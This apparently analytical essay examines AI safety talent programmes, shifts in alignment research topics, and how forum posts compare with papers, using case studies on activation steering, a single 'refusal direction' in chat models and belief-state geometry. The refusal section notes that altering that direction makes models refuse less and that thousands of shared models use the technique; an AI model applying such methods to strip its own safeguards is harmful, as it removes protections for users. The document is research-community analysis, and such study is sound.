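### Do the programmes cause the papers?

In 2026, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 talent programmes, including MATS, LASR Labs, AI Safety Camp, SPAR and Apart Research. The auditor used AI to find their published results, then checked every figure against the original page. None of the 17 had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had decided in advance how it would measure success.

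Without a comparison group, nobody can separate what a programme teaches from whom it selects. Suppose 60% of fellows publish within two years, but 30% of rejected applicants do. The difference of 30 points has two parts:

difference in publication rates = effect of the programme + difference that would have existed anyway

Suppose 60% of fellows publish a paper, compared with 30% of rejected applicants. The programme raised the fellows' rate by 10 percentage points if 50% of them would have published without it, and by 30 points if only 30% would have. The published figures for MATS don't include the rate for rejected applicants, and nobody can directly observe how many fellows would have published without the programme.

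MATS's own analysis gives some reason to think selection matters. Applications partly predicted who would later publish, and earlier publications were among the best predictors. If MATS puts more weight on earlier publications when choosing fellows, its publication rate could rise without any improvement in the training. The 2024 survey offers another hint, as 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that determined might well have found another way to do research, though perhaps more slowly.

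The auditor suggested comparing applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed out. Near the cutoff, differences in score are mostly noise, so the two groups should be similar apart from the programme. Programmes already have the scores, and publications are public, so the comparison wouldn't need a survey. A natural starting point would be MATS's 63 waitlisted applicants from summer 2026, excluding any who later got a place.

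One cohort would be too small. With 63 people on each side and publication rates around 50%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 17 percentage points, which could easily hide a worthwhile effect. The auditor therefore wanted programmes to pool their data. But many people whom MATS turns down presumably go to LASR, SPAR or somewhere similar, so even a pooled study would measure how much better MATS is than their next option. A funder may want to know how much better it is than no programme.

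A MATS director replied that the programme mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety faster, whether or not they would have joined the field eventually. A commenter had proposed choosing fellows partly at random, but the director opposed this because mentors are volunteers who insist on working with the best applicants, and weaker matches could waste their time. The director also said that Coefficient Giving, a major funder, had evaluated MATS in detail several times but never published the evaluations.

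These are fair objections to random selection, but they don't apply to the auditor's design, which only looks back at decisions mentors have already made. The design could also test the claim about speed, by comparing how long each group took to publish a first paper. Another commenter pointed out that most of a programme's value may come from a few exceptional fellows, and that a study of people near the cutoff would miss them. The auditor answered that exceptional people are also the most likely to succeed without help.

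ML4Good, a training programme that wasn't among the 17, responded by publishing an impact assessment it had previously shown only to a funder. The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good aims to include one for its next cohort.

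## Have these routes changed what independent researchers write?

Published alignment research has become much more experimental since 2020, mainly because many new people have started publishing experiments. It is much less clear whether the people who used to write conceptual forum posts have switched. Nobody seems to have followed the same independent researchers for several years and recorded what they wrote about, in what form, and how soon they made it public. The available evidence is a text analysis from 2022, two recent counts of conference papers, and much testimony.

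### The split in 2022

For *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues collected 2,138 items from the forum and 707 from arXiv, then used software to group them by textual similarity, without choosing the topics in advance. Theoretical work was mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. This split existed three years before arXiv restricted position papers. The analysis can't show why, but theorists may have expected arXiv to refuse their work or had all the readers they wanted on the forum.

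In *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, a shorter version for the forum, Kirchner and colleagues report that six researchers had more than 60 items each, while most had far fewer. If two or three of those six had changed subject, the forum's totals would have shifted even if no one else had changed. The team also found that an apparent recent fall in arXiv papers was caused by a fault in their data. Anyone who extends the series will need to check for similar faults before drawing conclusions from a trend.

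*Unintentional AI safety research* reports that about half of the people Thibodeau and colleagues surveyed in 2022 called the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research. Repeating the question would be an easy way to see whether habits have changed. Counting Alignment Forum posts would be a worse test because the site is meant to hold only especially good work, as *So, geez there’s a lot of AI content these days* explains.

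### Conference papers became more experimental

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. They mainly studied how often safety research deals with racism, but they also report the share of safety papers on each topic. The paper counts below are calculated from their percentages.

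| Topic | Share in 2020 | Papers in 2020 | Share in 2025 | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% | 19 | 32.5% | about 420 |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% | 6 | 60% | about 770 |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 6 | 0.6% | about 8 |
| All safety papers | 100% | 34 | 100% | about 1,290 |

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what an agent is and how it should reason. Conferences accepted about as many agent foundations papers in 2025 as in 2020, while safety papers as a whole increased almost 40-fold. Silva and Oduro write that agent foundations "almost disappeared", which is true of its share of safety papers, but that share could have collapsed without the theorists changing anything.

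*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), a LessWrong post, counts papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026. Of the 2,328 safety papers it finds, 27 are on agent foundations and 657 are on interpretability. Theory is rare at these conferences in both counts, but both used DeepSeek models and nearly the same categories, so they could share mistakes.

The two counts disagree about the early years. In the LessWrong count, adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model) was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022. Silva and Oduro find that interpretability made up more than half of safety papers in 2020. They left out attacks on narrow image-recognition systems, which may explain some of the difference. There were only 34 papers that year, so reclassifying a handful could also change the order.

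Both counts also leave out workshops and preprints, where many independent researchers publish first, and neither reports results for independent researchers separately. They cover what the large conferences accepted, so they are weak evidence of what a person on a six-month grant decided to work on.

### Wentworth's argument about easy problems

John Wentworth, an independent researcher in alignment theory, thinks the change in topic is a failure. In his December 2024 postmortem, *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compares most of the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He calls this streetlighting and blames it mainly on selection.

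His example has two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each get a few months in a programme like MATS or on a short grant. Alice studies how to get a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer. She comes to understand why this is hard, realises she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides for a human judge. He gets some small results on toy problems, so he keeps going and his funders keep paying. They can see that he has produced something but can't easily tell whether it will ever matter. After this has happened enough times, most of the researchers who remain are working on problems like Bob's.

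Wentworth adds that newcomers tend to flinch from a problem when they can't see how to start on it, and then find a reason to do something easier. They may assume the difficulty away, or say that future AI systems will deal with it.

Neither part of the argument depends on peer review. Bob could put his toy results in a forum post and still have something to show a funder. Conferences probably increase the pressure, since they add a deadline and require evidence that reviewers can check in a few hours, but researchers would feel some of it even if nobody wrote papers. Wentworth also assumes that the field is streetlighting and says he isn't trying to convince anyone of this. He explains how it might have happened, and allows that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

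Commenters under *The Field of AI Alignment* questioned both Wentworth's example and his conclusion. One thought he was far too sure that Alice's problem was hopeless for her and that Bob's was useless. The commenter argued that theoretical objections show that each approach fails in the worst case, but don't rule out a patchwork of partial solutions. Another guessed that alignment researchers had lost about as much by persisting with doomed or irrelevant ideas as by choosing easy ones, and pointed to research agendas from 2018 that have made little progress since.

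A third commenter said that most work in any field is poor, and that progress happens anyway. The commenter recalled that, in the race to build more capable AI, many academics disliked GPT-2 and hardly anyone noticed the paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably models improve with size. Wentworth replied that he was complaining about which alignment work became popular, not how much of it was bad. But he agreed that interpretability might be on course to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. Interpretability is the biggest topic in the LessWrong count, so although conferences may be publishing too little theory, their most popular subject is, by his own account, one of the better ones.

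The same count also includes only nine papers on control, which tests whether safeguards would hold if a model tried to get around them, and five on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. Both topics are experimental and small teams can make progress on them, so there should be more papers if conferences simply rewarded tractable experiments. Some papers on these topics may be counted under others, such as monitoring, which has 53, because each paper got only one main topic.

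LessWrong users still disagreed about the postmortem when they reviewed it later. One gave it a negative score and said much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation. Another gave it a positive score but thought people could also do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without setting out to solve the whole problem.

### Did experiments and review remove weak work?

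One critic in the thread held almost the opposite view to Wentworth's, calling theoretical agent foundations "a castle in the clouds". The critic thought the field's biggest mistake was waiting so long to experiment on real models. Early arguments had relied on analogies with evolution, and on simplifications like an agent with unlimited computing power or a sharp boundary between an agent's mind and the world.

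A defender answered that machine learning makes the same simplifications. For example, the standard proof that neural networks can approximate any function ignores limits on computing power. The defender asked for grounded predictions about superintelligent systems, but was unimpressed by those offered because they didn't address whether such a system would seize resources or resist control.

This is an argument for doing experiments, which forum authors can run without submitting them anywhere. There is little evidence on whether peer review itself removed weak work. Nanda's team did find where their explanation fitted badly when they tested extra networks for the grokking paper, but that made a strong project more accurate rather than removing a weak one. Showing that review weeds out weak projects would require a record of authors who dropped a method after a simple baseline beat it. Those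 authors seldom write about it, so such cases would be hard to find even if there were many.

### What researchers say they changed

A researcher in the same thread thought almost all junior researchers "paper grind" for longer than they should. They wrote that one good paper is worth having because it shows that you can do the work. They had stopped chasing papers six months earlier and were much happier, and would have stopped sooner if short grants hadn't required visible progress.

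Another person described spending months at a time on the hard version of the problem, alone and unfunded, and burning out every time. They felt that funders had failed people like them, but accepted that grifters could easily exploit a careless fix.

A physics PhD student wanted to move into alignment but suspected that joining MATS would mean doing streetlight research. Some commenters told the student to apply anyway, since a fellow can learn a lot from mentors and colleagues even on a useless project. One replied that the useless project would use up the student's motivation and create social pressure to do more of the same, and would rather have given the student $30,000 a year to think from scratch. Another strongly defended mentorship but agreed that fellows shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early, and was trying to arrange one or two years of support without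 a six-month deadline.

All of these people blame money, or programmes that lead to money. None describes dropping a question because a conference would have rejected it. The accounts of fitting work to a venue involve smaller decisions. Nanda moved his speculation about grokking into appendices, and MATS considered scoping projects to fit conference deadlines. People who comment under an attack on the field may be unusually unhappy with it, so the thread can't be used to estimate how common these experiences are.

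### What else could explain the shift?

Conference papers on safety were already overwhelmingly experimental when arXiv restricted position papers, so the tighter rules of 2025 and 2026 cannot have caused that.

Better models are a more convincing explanation. Safety papers at the three conferences rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024, soon after chatbots became widely used and capable open models became available. Silva and Oduro find that red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards grew as companies deployed chat models. In 2020, researchers had hardly any chatbots in which to study refusals of dangerous requests. By 2024, one person with a rented GPU could run an experiment on this in a weekend, and a small team could test many of the old conceptual questions.

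Much of the growth in numbers came from new entrants. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers in the LessWrong count had a detectable link to a safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available (16%) had such a link. The method misses roughly a tenth of affiliations, far too few to explain the difference. Most of the recent papers therefore came from people outside the groups Wentworth was criticising. Many of these people presumably already worked in machine learning and had never written a forum post.

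Wentworth thinks university clubs linked to the effective altruism movement recruited too many ordinary science undergraduates who lacked the skill for hard problems. This looks wrong for MATS. A commenter with the programme's figures replied that only about 20% of participants in the previous four or so rounds were undergraduates, about half were working professionals, and student groups ranked sixth among sources of applicants. Professionals can choose easy problems too, so the figures weaken his account of recruitment more than his argument about selection.

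Training may have nudged people towards experiments before any reviewer saw their work. Another commenter said that BlueDot, which runs a popular introductory course on AI safety, had dropped its agent foundations module and seemed to prepare people mostly for empirical work at AI laboratories.

Theory also lost ground for reasons specific to the field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had promoted agent foundations, more or less declared defeat. A commenter it had once supported said many people concluded that the whole approach was doomed, though the problem might have been the institute's version of it. The commenter thought the institute had paid too little attention to earlier research and become something of an echo chamber. If that is right, some people gave up theory because its best-known advocates had lost hope in it.

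The effect of funders is harder to isolate. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers, and no other philanthropic funder appears in more than ten. A funder that dominant could easily influence what people who depend on grants work on, but an acknowledgement doesn't show whether it changed someone's topic or funded work they were already doing. Comparing what successful and rejected applicants wrote before and after the decision would help distinguish these cases.

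The evidence on laboratory hiring is similarly indirect. Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 of the papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51, often as co-authors or mentors on work led by others. A junior researcher who wants a job at one of these companies has an obvious reason to study what its staff study, but the number who have changed topic for that reason is unknown.

The rise in conference experiments therefore comes more from new models and new people than from forum authors changing their minds. The need for visible results could still decide what an independent researcher who depends on a series of short grants writes, but this would barely show in totals dominated by university groups.

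### Have posts become paper summaries?

There seems to be no year-by-year data showing whether the form of independent researchers' LessWrong posts has changed. To collect it, somebody could draw a random sample of these posts from each year since 2018, label each as a self-contained essay, part of a sequence or a summary of a paper, and count how many link to a paper by the same author. The LessWrong post that counts conference papers mentions forum posts only as possible future work.

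Some of the material needed to study this question already exists. The team behind a yearly review of technical AI safety says in *Methodology* that it drew on all Alignment Forum posts and all LessWrong posts filed under AI for the year to November 2025. It has published its code and about 3,300 candidate links. The finished review would be a bad sample because, by the team's account, it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning things you could already write a paper on. The review's growth from about 300 links in 2024 to about 800 is also a poor measure of output, since the team searched harder the second time.

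So far there are only examples, and they suggest different answers. Kirchner and colleagues used the forum to publish a shortened manuscript. The LessWrong count of conference papers was published as a post, a website and public data, with no accompanying paper. A survey found that LessWrong posts were the most common type of publication among people from MATS's early cohorts, but it didn't separate essays from announcements.

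### Do researchers hold ideas back for deadlines?

A useful measure of timing is the gap between an author's first public description of an idea and the preprint. If authors delay posting because of conferences, posts should cluster just after the NeurIPS and ICLR deadlines, and fellows' posts should cluster more than other people's. LessWrong and arXiv both record dates, so this would be fairly easy to test, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

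The answer may be mixed. ICLR and TMLR accept work that has already appeared on a forum, so authors have no reason under their rules to delay posting. But a fellow with seven weeks until a deadline probably won't take the time to write a careful post. Some authors will also worry that if they post early, a rival could finish the experiment first.

Public dates also don't show when people shared ideas privately. One commenter on the postmortem wrote that Einstein did his early work largely alone, and that a forum might have sped it up by letting others respond before he had anything publishable. Another noted that Einstein sent more than 14,500 letters in his lifetime and Darwin at least 7,591, but didn't say how many were about science. A fellow who discusses a half-formed idea with six colleagues over lunch is also sharing it early, even if the first public record of it is a finished preprint.

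### What still appears only on forums?

The number of agent foundations papers, about eight a year, could be low because conferences reject most submissions on the topic or because few people submit. Counts of accepted papers can't show which. ICLR keeps rejected papers online, so anyone could apply the same classification to them and compare acceptance rates by topic. The answer would be rough, because the numbers would be small and theorists who never submitted would still be missing.

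The Alignment Journal's founders think some work is being excluded. They say people commonly report that conferences serve foundational work badly, partly because they lack suitable reviewers. The founders want to publish careful work that reviewers might reject because it doesn't improve a benchmark score. Their aim is close to Wentworth's proposal for separate venues where people working on the core problems can talk to each other.

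Even this journal may not take the most speculative writing. A commenter who considers most of the key questions in alignment philosophical asked whether it would accept philosophy that was unsettled even in the author's own mind. The reply was that a new technical journal takes a risk when it publishes in fields with less objective standards, and that "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us". Invited to list papers that showed what the journal should include, the commenter suggested Eliezer Yudkowsky's paper on decision theory and linked to a series of posts about agency and values. The commenter conceded that the posts were unclearly explained and probably couldn't go in a journal, but thought they might make a good paper a fifth as long.

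So it is hard to tell whether the posts stay out of journals through exclusion or choice. A journal would reject them in their current form, but the author could write the shorter paper and hasn't. Byrnes's argument that writing papers takes time from research may be a good reason not to. Staying on the forum is even easier to defend when an idea is a week old, because the author may learn from the comments that it doesn't work.

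Researchers seem to leave short negative results unpublished by choice. An established user could post a two-paragraph account of a failure on LessWrong the same afternoon, yet commenters on the postmortem thought people rarely write such accounts even there. One compared the problem to cognitive neuroscience, where researchers took a long time to realise how much effort they had wasted on studies that others had already tried without success. Since no editor has to approve these posts, the more likely obstacle is that reporting a failed method does little for the author's next grant application, even if it would save someone else weeks of work.

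## Is the same work received differently as a post and as a paper?

At least three well-known alignment results exist as both a forum post and a paper by largely the same people. They cover how to steer a language model by editing its internal activity, what makes chat models refuse requests, and how a network represents uncertainty. In each case we can see what the paper added and who noticed each version.

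### Steering a language model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them from layer to layer. In May 2023 Alex Turner and several co-authors explained on LessWrong how to change what the model GPT-2-XL wrote by adding to these numbers. They ran the model on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate", took the difference between the two sets of activations, and added a multiple of it while the model was completing a different sentence:

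new activations = ordinary activations + c × (activations for "Love" − activations for "Hate")

With c = 5, a sentence that began "I hate you because" ended in compliments. The team called the difference a steering vector. They admitted picking the best of three outputs for their examples, and they listed failures, such as spending an hour looking for a vector that would make the model speak French without finding one.

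Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) added systematic tests in *Activation Addition*, the preprint that followed in August. With a wedding vector, the model mentioned weddings in more than 90% of its completions of an unrelated prompt, compared with about 2% without it. The vector hardly affected its answers to unrelated factual questions. Gavin Leech, the co-author who served as technical writer, records 190 hours of work on the project. That is more than Rice and Manheim together spent converting the post on agent designs, though his figure probably includes later revisions.

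Those revisions made the claims more modest. In a 2024 arXiv version, retitled *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), the team still claimed state-of-the-art results at making text less toxic and more positive. They dropped that claim in the version they prepared for ICLR 2025, which compared steering with several other methods. On one benchmark, steering lowered the average toxicity score from 0.127 to 0.101, but the best competing method lowered it to 0.090. On another, steering reduced toxicity by 6%, compared with 37% for the best alternative, and made the text much less fluent. The team explained that stronger methods had since come out and that their broader tests had gone less well.

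Leech still lists the paper as a preprint, so ICLR probably didn't accept it. Turner co-authored a follow-up, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which applied a related method to a newer chat model and won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Readers of the forum version, *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions*, had been harder to satisfy on one point. One asked how anyone knew that steering had reduced flattery by more than ordinary further training could have.

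### Why chat models refuse

The second result came from a MATS project that Neel Nanda supervised. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), posted on 27 April, reported that one direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. Andy Arditi later co-wrote the study of AI-generated text at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop.

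The team was already writing *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* when it introduced the post as a preview of the paper, so this wasn't a conversion in the usual sense. The preprint appeared on 17 June, 51 days after the post, with revisions in July and October (Arditi, 2024). A version appeared at an ICML workshop that summer, and the paper appeared in the main programme of NeurIPS (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024).

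Forum readers asked for some of the evidence reviewers would have wanted. One pointed out that a few good examples couldn't show that an altered model still worked normally, and Arditi replied that the team was planning standard tests for the paper. Another reader found in a quick check that an altered model predicted ordinary text slightly better than the original, but the two copies had been compressed by different amounts, which could have produced the difference. The paper covered 13 models and included the standard tests. It also added two authors, who had both commented on a draft of the post.

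### How a network represents uncertainty

A simple example illustrates the third result. A machine prints a 0, then a 1, then a random 0 or 1, and then repeats. Someone who arrives partway through and sees a 1 can't be sure where the machine is in its cycle. That 1 is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit, so the odds are 2 to 1 that the random digit comes next. If the machine then prints another 1, the observer knows that the second 1 was the random digit and that a 0 must follow.

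With three possible states, each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle, and new observations move the observer from point to point. For some machines the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, 16 April 2024) described training a small transformer to predict the output of such a machine. Adam Shai and four collaborators had worked out in advance what the fractal should look like, and they found it in the network's activations. The result was surprising because the network had kept distinctions that sometimes made no difference to its next prediction.

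Shai listed several limits in the post. The team had tested only very small examples. They had found the pattern but hadn't tested whether the network moved through it as an ideal observer would. The post also covered only the last layer, though in some of their other experiments the pattern was spread over earlier layers. The paper has the same title and covers both cases. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) put it on arXiv on 24 May, and it appeared at NeurIPS that year.

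| | Steering | Refusal | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | May 2023 | 27 April 2024 | 16 April 2024 |
| First preprint | August 2023 | 17 June 2024 | 24 May 2024 |
| Main additions | Systematic tests, later comparisons with rival methods | Standard tests of whether altered models still work normally | Cases where the pattern is spread over several layers |
| Conference | Version prepared for ICLR 2025, probably not accepted | NeurIPS 2024 | NeurIPS 2024 |

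Both of the 2024 posts went up several weeks before that year's NeurIPS deadline. The two teams evidently weren't afraid that a rival would submit the same idea first, though two teams can't show whether conference deadlines make most authors hold ideas back.

### Can a post do without a paper?

By contrast, the best-known paper on SolidGoldMagikarp was written by people other than those who first posted about it. In February 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins posted on LessWrong about strange words that caused odd output from OpenAI's models. A model asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" might produce a different word. Language models break text into fragments called tokens, and this one was a Reddit username. It had probably been common enough in one collection of text to get its own token, but then hardly appeared in the model's training data.

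In 2024 Sander Land and Max Bartolo, of the AI company Cohere, published *Fishing for Magikarp* at EMNLP, another large conference on natural language processing. They developed an automatic way to find such neglected tokens and applied it to many models. The paper takes its title from the post and cites it, so academics could build on the discovery and credit it even without a paper to cite. The name probably helped, because people who had heard "SolidGoldMagikarp" were unlikely to forget it, while a search for a sober description of the problem might never have led to the post.

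### What the comparisons can't separate

All of these posts did well on the forum, and authors are more likely to convert their best work into papers. A fairer test would include posts that hardly anyone read. One post from February 2026, which links to the refusal post, is about whether a single direction is enough to explain refusal in small models. It got 0 points, and a post with the same title in March got 11. A writer in that position might gain much more from a paper than Nanda's fellows did, or the paper might go unread too.

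The paper also comes later and usually contains better evidence. If it gets more attention, that may be because of the extra experiments, the conference's approval or the readers the post had already attracted. Nobody can say how the refusal paper would have done without the seven weeks of forum discussion before it.

Citation counts understate the influence of posts. Before 17 June 2024, the post was the only source to cite for the refusal result. A preprint appeared that day, and most academics would cite it even if they had first read about the result on LessWrong. Those citations add only to the paper's count. Google Scholar and similar indexes also miss many references to web pages.

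### Do papers get more readers?

The clearest numbers are for *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. In a later review under the post, the project's supervisor, evidently Nanda, wrote that the paper had more than 400 citations, the most of any MATS paper he had supervised. He also wrote that, for a while, many people named the paper when he asked what had got them into interpretability. By comparison, the forum lists 29 later posts and comments that link to the post.

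One total counts academic papers and the other counts forum pages, so they don't conflict. The forum also lists 29 links to Shai's post, although the two works were received very differently outside it. At least for these two, forum links are a poor measure of wider influence.

The size of the audience also depended on what people could do with the result. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosts about 5,000 models labelled as using an adaptation of the refusal team's technique, and three of them have more than 100,000 downloads each. Many of those users probably found the technique through other people's software and tutorials, without reading the post or the paper. Nanda had expected little interest. He already considered it standard wisdom that models represent most concepts as single directions, and the project had started as an attempt at something more ambitious. He now thinks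 the practical demonstration captured people's interest.

Shai's experience is the best evidence for what a post alone can do. He had spent a decade in neuroscience and wasn't sure he could contribute to AI research. About 600 days after publishing *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, he wrote that Simplex, the research organisation he started with Paul Riechers, would probably not exist in its present form without the post. They had secured seed funding just before the post came out, but he thought they had relied heavily on it to raise more money and attract staff. Simplex had grown to about ten people.

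Shai gives the credit to the post, not the NeurIPS paper. He had spent so long on the explanations that friends told him to just publish it, and he was glad he hadn't listened. Two days after the post went up, another forum user published an explainer on why the fractal mattered, which got 189 points. Shai's recollection can't isolate the post's effect, and the NeurIPS acceptance a few months later may have reassured a funder. Still, the people he most needed to reach were on the forum, so gaining more readers elsewhere, the benefit Brauner expected from preprints, mattered less to Shai.

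### Do readers trust papers more?

None of the three cases measures whether strangers take a paper more seriously than a post. To test that, someone would have to show the same experiment to two comparable groups of readers, as a post to one and as a paper to the other, and ask how much they believed it.

The cases are better evidence about whether a paper deserves extra trust than about whether readers give it more. For steering it clearly does, because the ICLR version includes comparisons with strong competing methods that made the method look worse. These comparisons were the main improvement, and the authors could also have made them in a post. But they withdrew their boldest claim in the version they prepared for a conference, so reviewers, or the expectation of review, may have helped.

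The refusal case reflects less well on peer review. The titles of the post and the NeurIPS paper make nearly the same claim, which later work has complicated. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's abilities. It finds that these correspond to different directions, but that the directions have similar effects on how often a model refuses, so the original idea is still a useful approximation. Arditi's team had already warned readers of the post that they were far from a complete understanding and didn't know what the direction really represented.

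A forum post made a similar correction to work on steering. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, by researchers from two university groups, explains that many steering methods prove unreliable under closer testing and often fail outside the setting they were developed in. A reader who trusted the award-winning paper and ignored the post would have been too optimistic about steering.

### Do other researchers build on papers more?

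Researchers built on all three results and on SolidGoldMagikarp, so a result doesn't need a paper for others to build on it. A paper may be more useful as the results spread. Nanda thinks the refusal work inspired research at every frontier laboratory, and one of his favourite follow-ups is a paper from Meta on protecting models against the technique. A company researcher writing for a conference can cite a NeurIPS paper without explaining what LessWrong is.

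Shai's collaborators continued to publish, mostly in papers. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning publications, lists a follow-up by Riechers, Shai and two others that appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024 and at ICML in 2025. The *Simplex Progress Report* (2025) also describes extending the theory to a broader kind of computation, closer to quantum computing. Yet Shai regretted writing only one post about the organisation's work since the first. He thought the interpretability community needed ideas that the team had refined but hardly shared. Conference papers evidently hadn't shared these ideas with that community as well as he wanted, which suggests that an author who moves from posts to papers can lose some readers while gaining others.

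### What happens when a post announces a paper?

Forum readers do notice such posts. The refusal preview has 257 points, a high score for a technical piece, even though it included a note that a fuller version was coming. It was also a complete explanation with results, examples and limits, so readers could learn nearly everything important without opening the paper. Many announcements are little more than an abstract and a link.

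An early post and a paper announcement may differ more in the kind of comments they get than in their scores. When Turner's team first posted about steering, readers argued at length about whether the idea was new. When the team later announced the preprint and its extra tests on the forum, one reader asked whether a graph obscured a small effect on unrelated text. By then the team had a literature review and a settled method, so commenters could change less. An author who wants help deciding what to test next is likely to get more of it by posting before the paper is finished.

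The *Simplex Progress Report*, which summarises several papers, got 112 points, fewer than the other user's explainer of Shai's first result. But the explainer came out two days after a popular post, and the report 15 months later. To find out whether readers prefer original posts, we would need to compare many pairs by the same authors on similar topics, and adjust for the general rise in forum scores and the authors' growing reputations.

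### Who was first?

The steering post caused an argument about credit almost immediately. Dan H, a machine learning researcher, asked why posts like this didn't discuss more related work. He had at first misread the layout and thought the section on earlier research was much shorter than it was. A site moderator counted about ten references, and the team later put the total at 14. In December 2022, another group had published a way to steer models by adding and subtracting changes to their weights, and Dan H also complained that the steering post mentioned it in only one sentence of a footnote.

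Turner's team answered that the two methods were very different, because the earlier one required further training and theirs needed only a couple of prompts. They expanded the literature review anyway. A commenter who sided with Dan H praised the post as more thorough than almost anything else on LessWrong, but thought it adapted well-explored ideas from research on images and language and could mislead forum readers into thinking those ideas were new. Both sides agreed that a direct comparison of the two methods would be worthwhile. The ICLR version lists the earlier method in a table of related approaches, but doesn't include it in the main toxicity and sentiment tests.

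Dan H thought priority should normally go to whoever first put a standard-sized paper on arXiv. Otherwise, he argued, people would rush out fragments to claim ideas before doing careful science. The worry is reasonable, but the rule would be unfair to people who publish a complete experiment on a forum. The steering post had code, tests and a literature review three months before the preprint. Under a strict arXiv rule, someone who read the post in May could have uploaded a paper in July and claimed to be first.

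A milder case began in October 2023, when researchers from the Center for AI Safety and elsewhere published *Representation Engineering*, a paper on reading and controlling a model's internal activity. VGEL.ME's *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, a popular introduction to the technique, gives that paper the main credit and mentions the steering post in brackets as "some similar work". Turner and colleagues point out in their ICLR version that *Representation Engineering* came after their own work. The post's format can't fully explain the difference in credit, since their preprint had been on arXiv since August. The later paper also covered more methods and gave the subject a memorable name.

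### The argument over refusal

Six months later the positions were reversed. Dan H, who had also worked on *Representation Engineering*, posted comments from its lead author, Andy Zou, under the refusal post. Zou wrote that one section of the paper "shows exactly this". The refusal team had read that section but hadn't mentioned it. The post had instructions for citing it but, at first, no section on related work.

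Arditi argued that his team's result was different because they had studied how to make many models refuse less, while the earlier section examined how to make a single model refuse more. Zou's group did have an online demonstration of making a model refuse less, but it covered one prompt on one model, and Arditi hadn't known about it. Dan H replied that knowingly leaving out the closest earlier experiments would normally count as citation misconduct, though he allowed that the norms for a blog post were weaker. His comment quickly fell to −18 points, which he took as retaliation.

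A third commenter, who wasn't on Arditi's team, also voted against him. This commenter had posted an even earlier and less effective attempt on the Alignment Forum. He or she thought the new post went well beyond both earlier attempts, and that people should be free to share research updates without a full literature review. Another reader, who knew everyone on the refusal team, thought both sides had wrongly assumed bad faith.

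They settled much of the dispute within days. Arditi apologised for leaving out related work and said the paper was always going to include it. The team added a section on earlier research and removed the citation instructions to make clear that the post was informal. Nanda agreed on X that the earlier paper was highly relevant and promised to cite it. The team never accepted that the two results were the same.

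Dan H eventually proposed that a rough draft needn't cover the literature, but a post that asks to be cited should. I think this is a good minimum because it is easy to follow and stops authors from claiming academic credit without giving it to others. But it doesn't fully protect earlier researchers, because forum readers form an impression of who discovered something whether or not the post asks to be cited. Even a proper reference list can't prevent this. Nanda often meets people who believe that the refusal paper introduced steering vectors, although the team discussed earlier steering work at length.

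### Making posts citable

A post has an author, a title, a date and a web address, which is enough to cite it, but its text can change. The refusal team edited their post several times in its first weeks, mostly with dated notes. Comments are less dependable. During the credit dispute, someone added "This should be cited" to a comment after Arditi replied to it, and he had to explain to later readers why his answer didn't address the request.

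arXiv avoids this problem by keeping numbered versions. The refusal preprint has three, each with its date, and anyone can cite the exact one they read. arXiv also gives each paper a DOI, which still works if the web address changes. An author who wants the same for a post can upload a PDF to Zenodo. Someone citing a post can save a copy in a web archive and give the date they read it.

Any browser can save a post as a rough PDF. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* is on one author's personal website as a printout of the forum page, with the date and address along the edge. The printout looks like a web page, but it preserves what the post said on 28 March 2025. Leech's page for the steering project is better for readers because it links to the original post, the announcement, the arXiv preprint and the ICLR submission, and includes the submission's text.

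Giving a post a DOI doesn't make an academic more likely to regard it as research. A DOI only identifies a document, and people also attach DOIs to datasets, slides and bad papers.

### Two interpretability communities

Some of the hostility in these arguments comes from a longer history. *Mechanistic?* (2024), by the interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, distinguishes two technical and two cultural meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". The narrow technical meaning requires a claim about what causes a model's behaviour, while the broad one covers any study of a model's internals. Culturally, some people use the term for work by one particular community, and others use it for interpretability as a whole.

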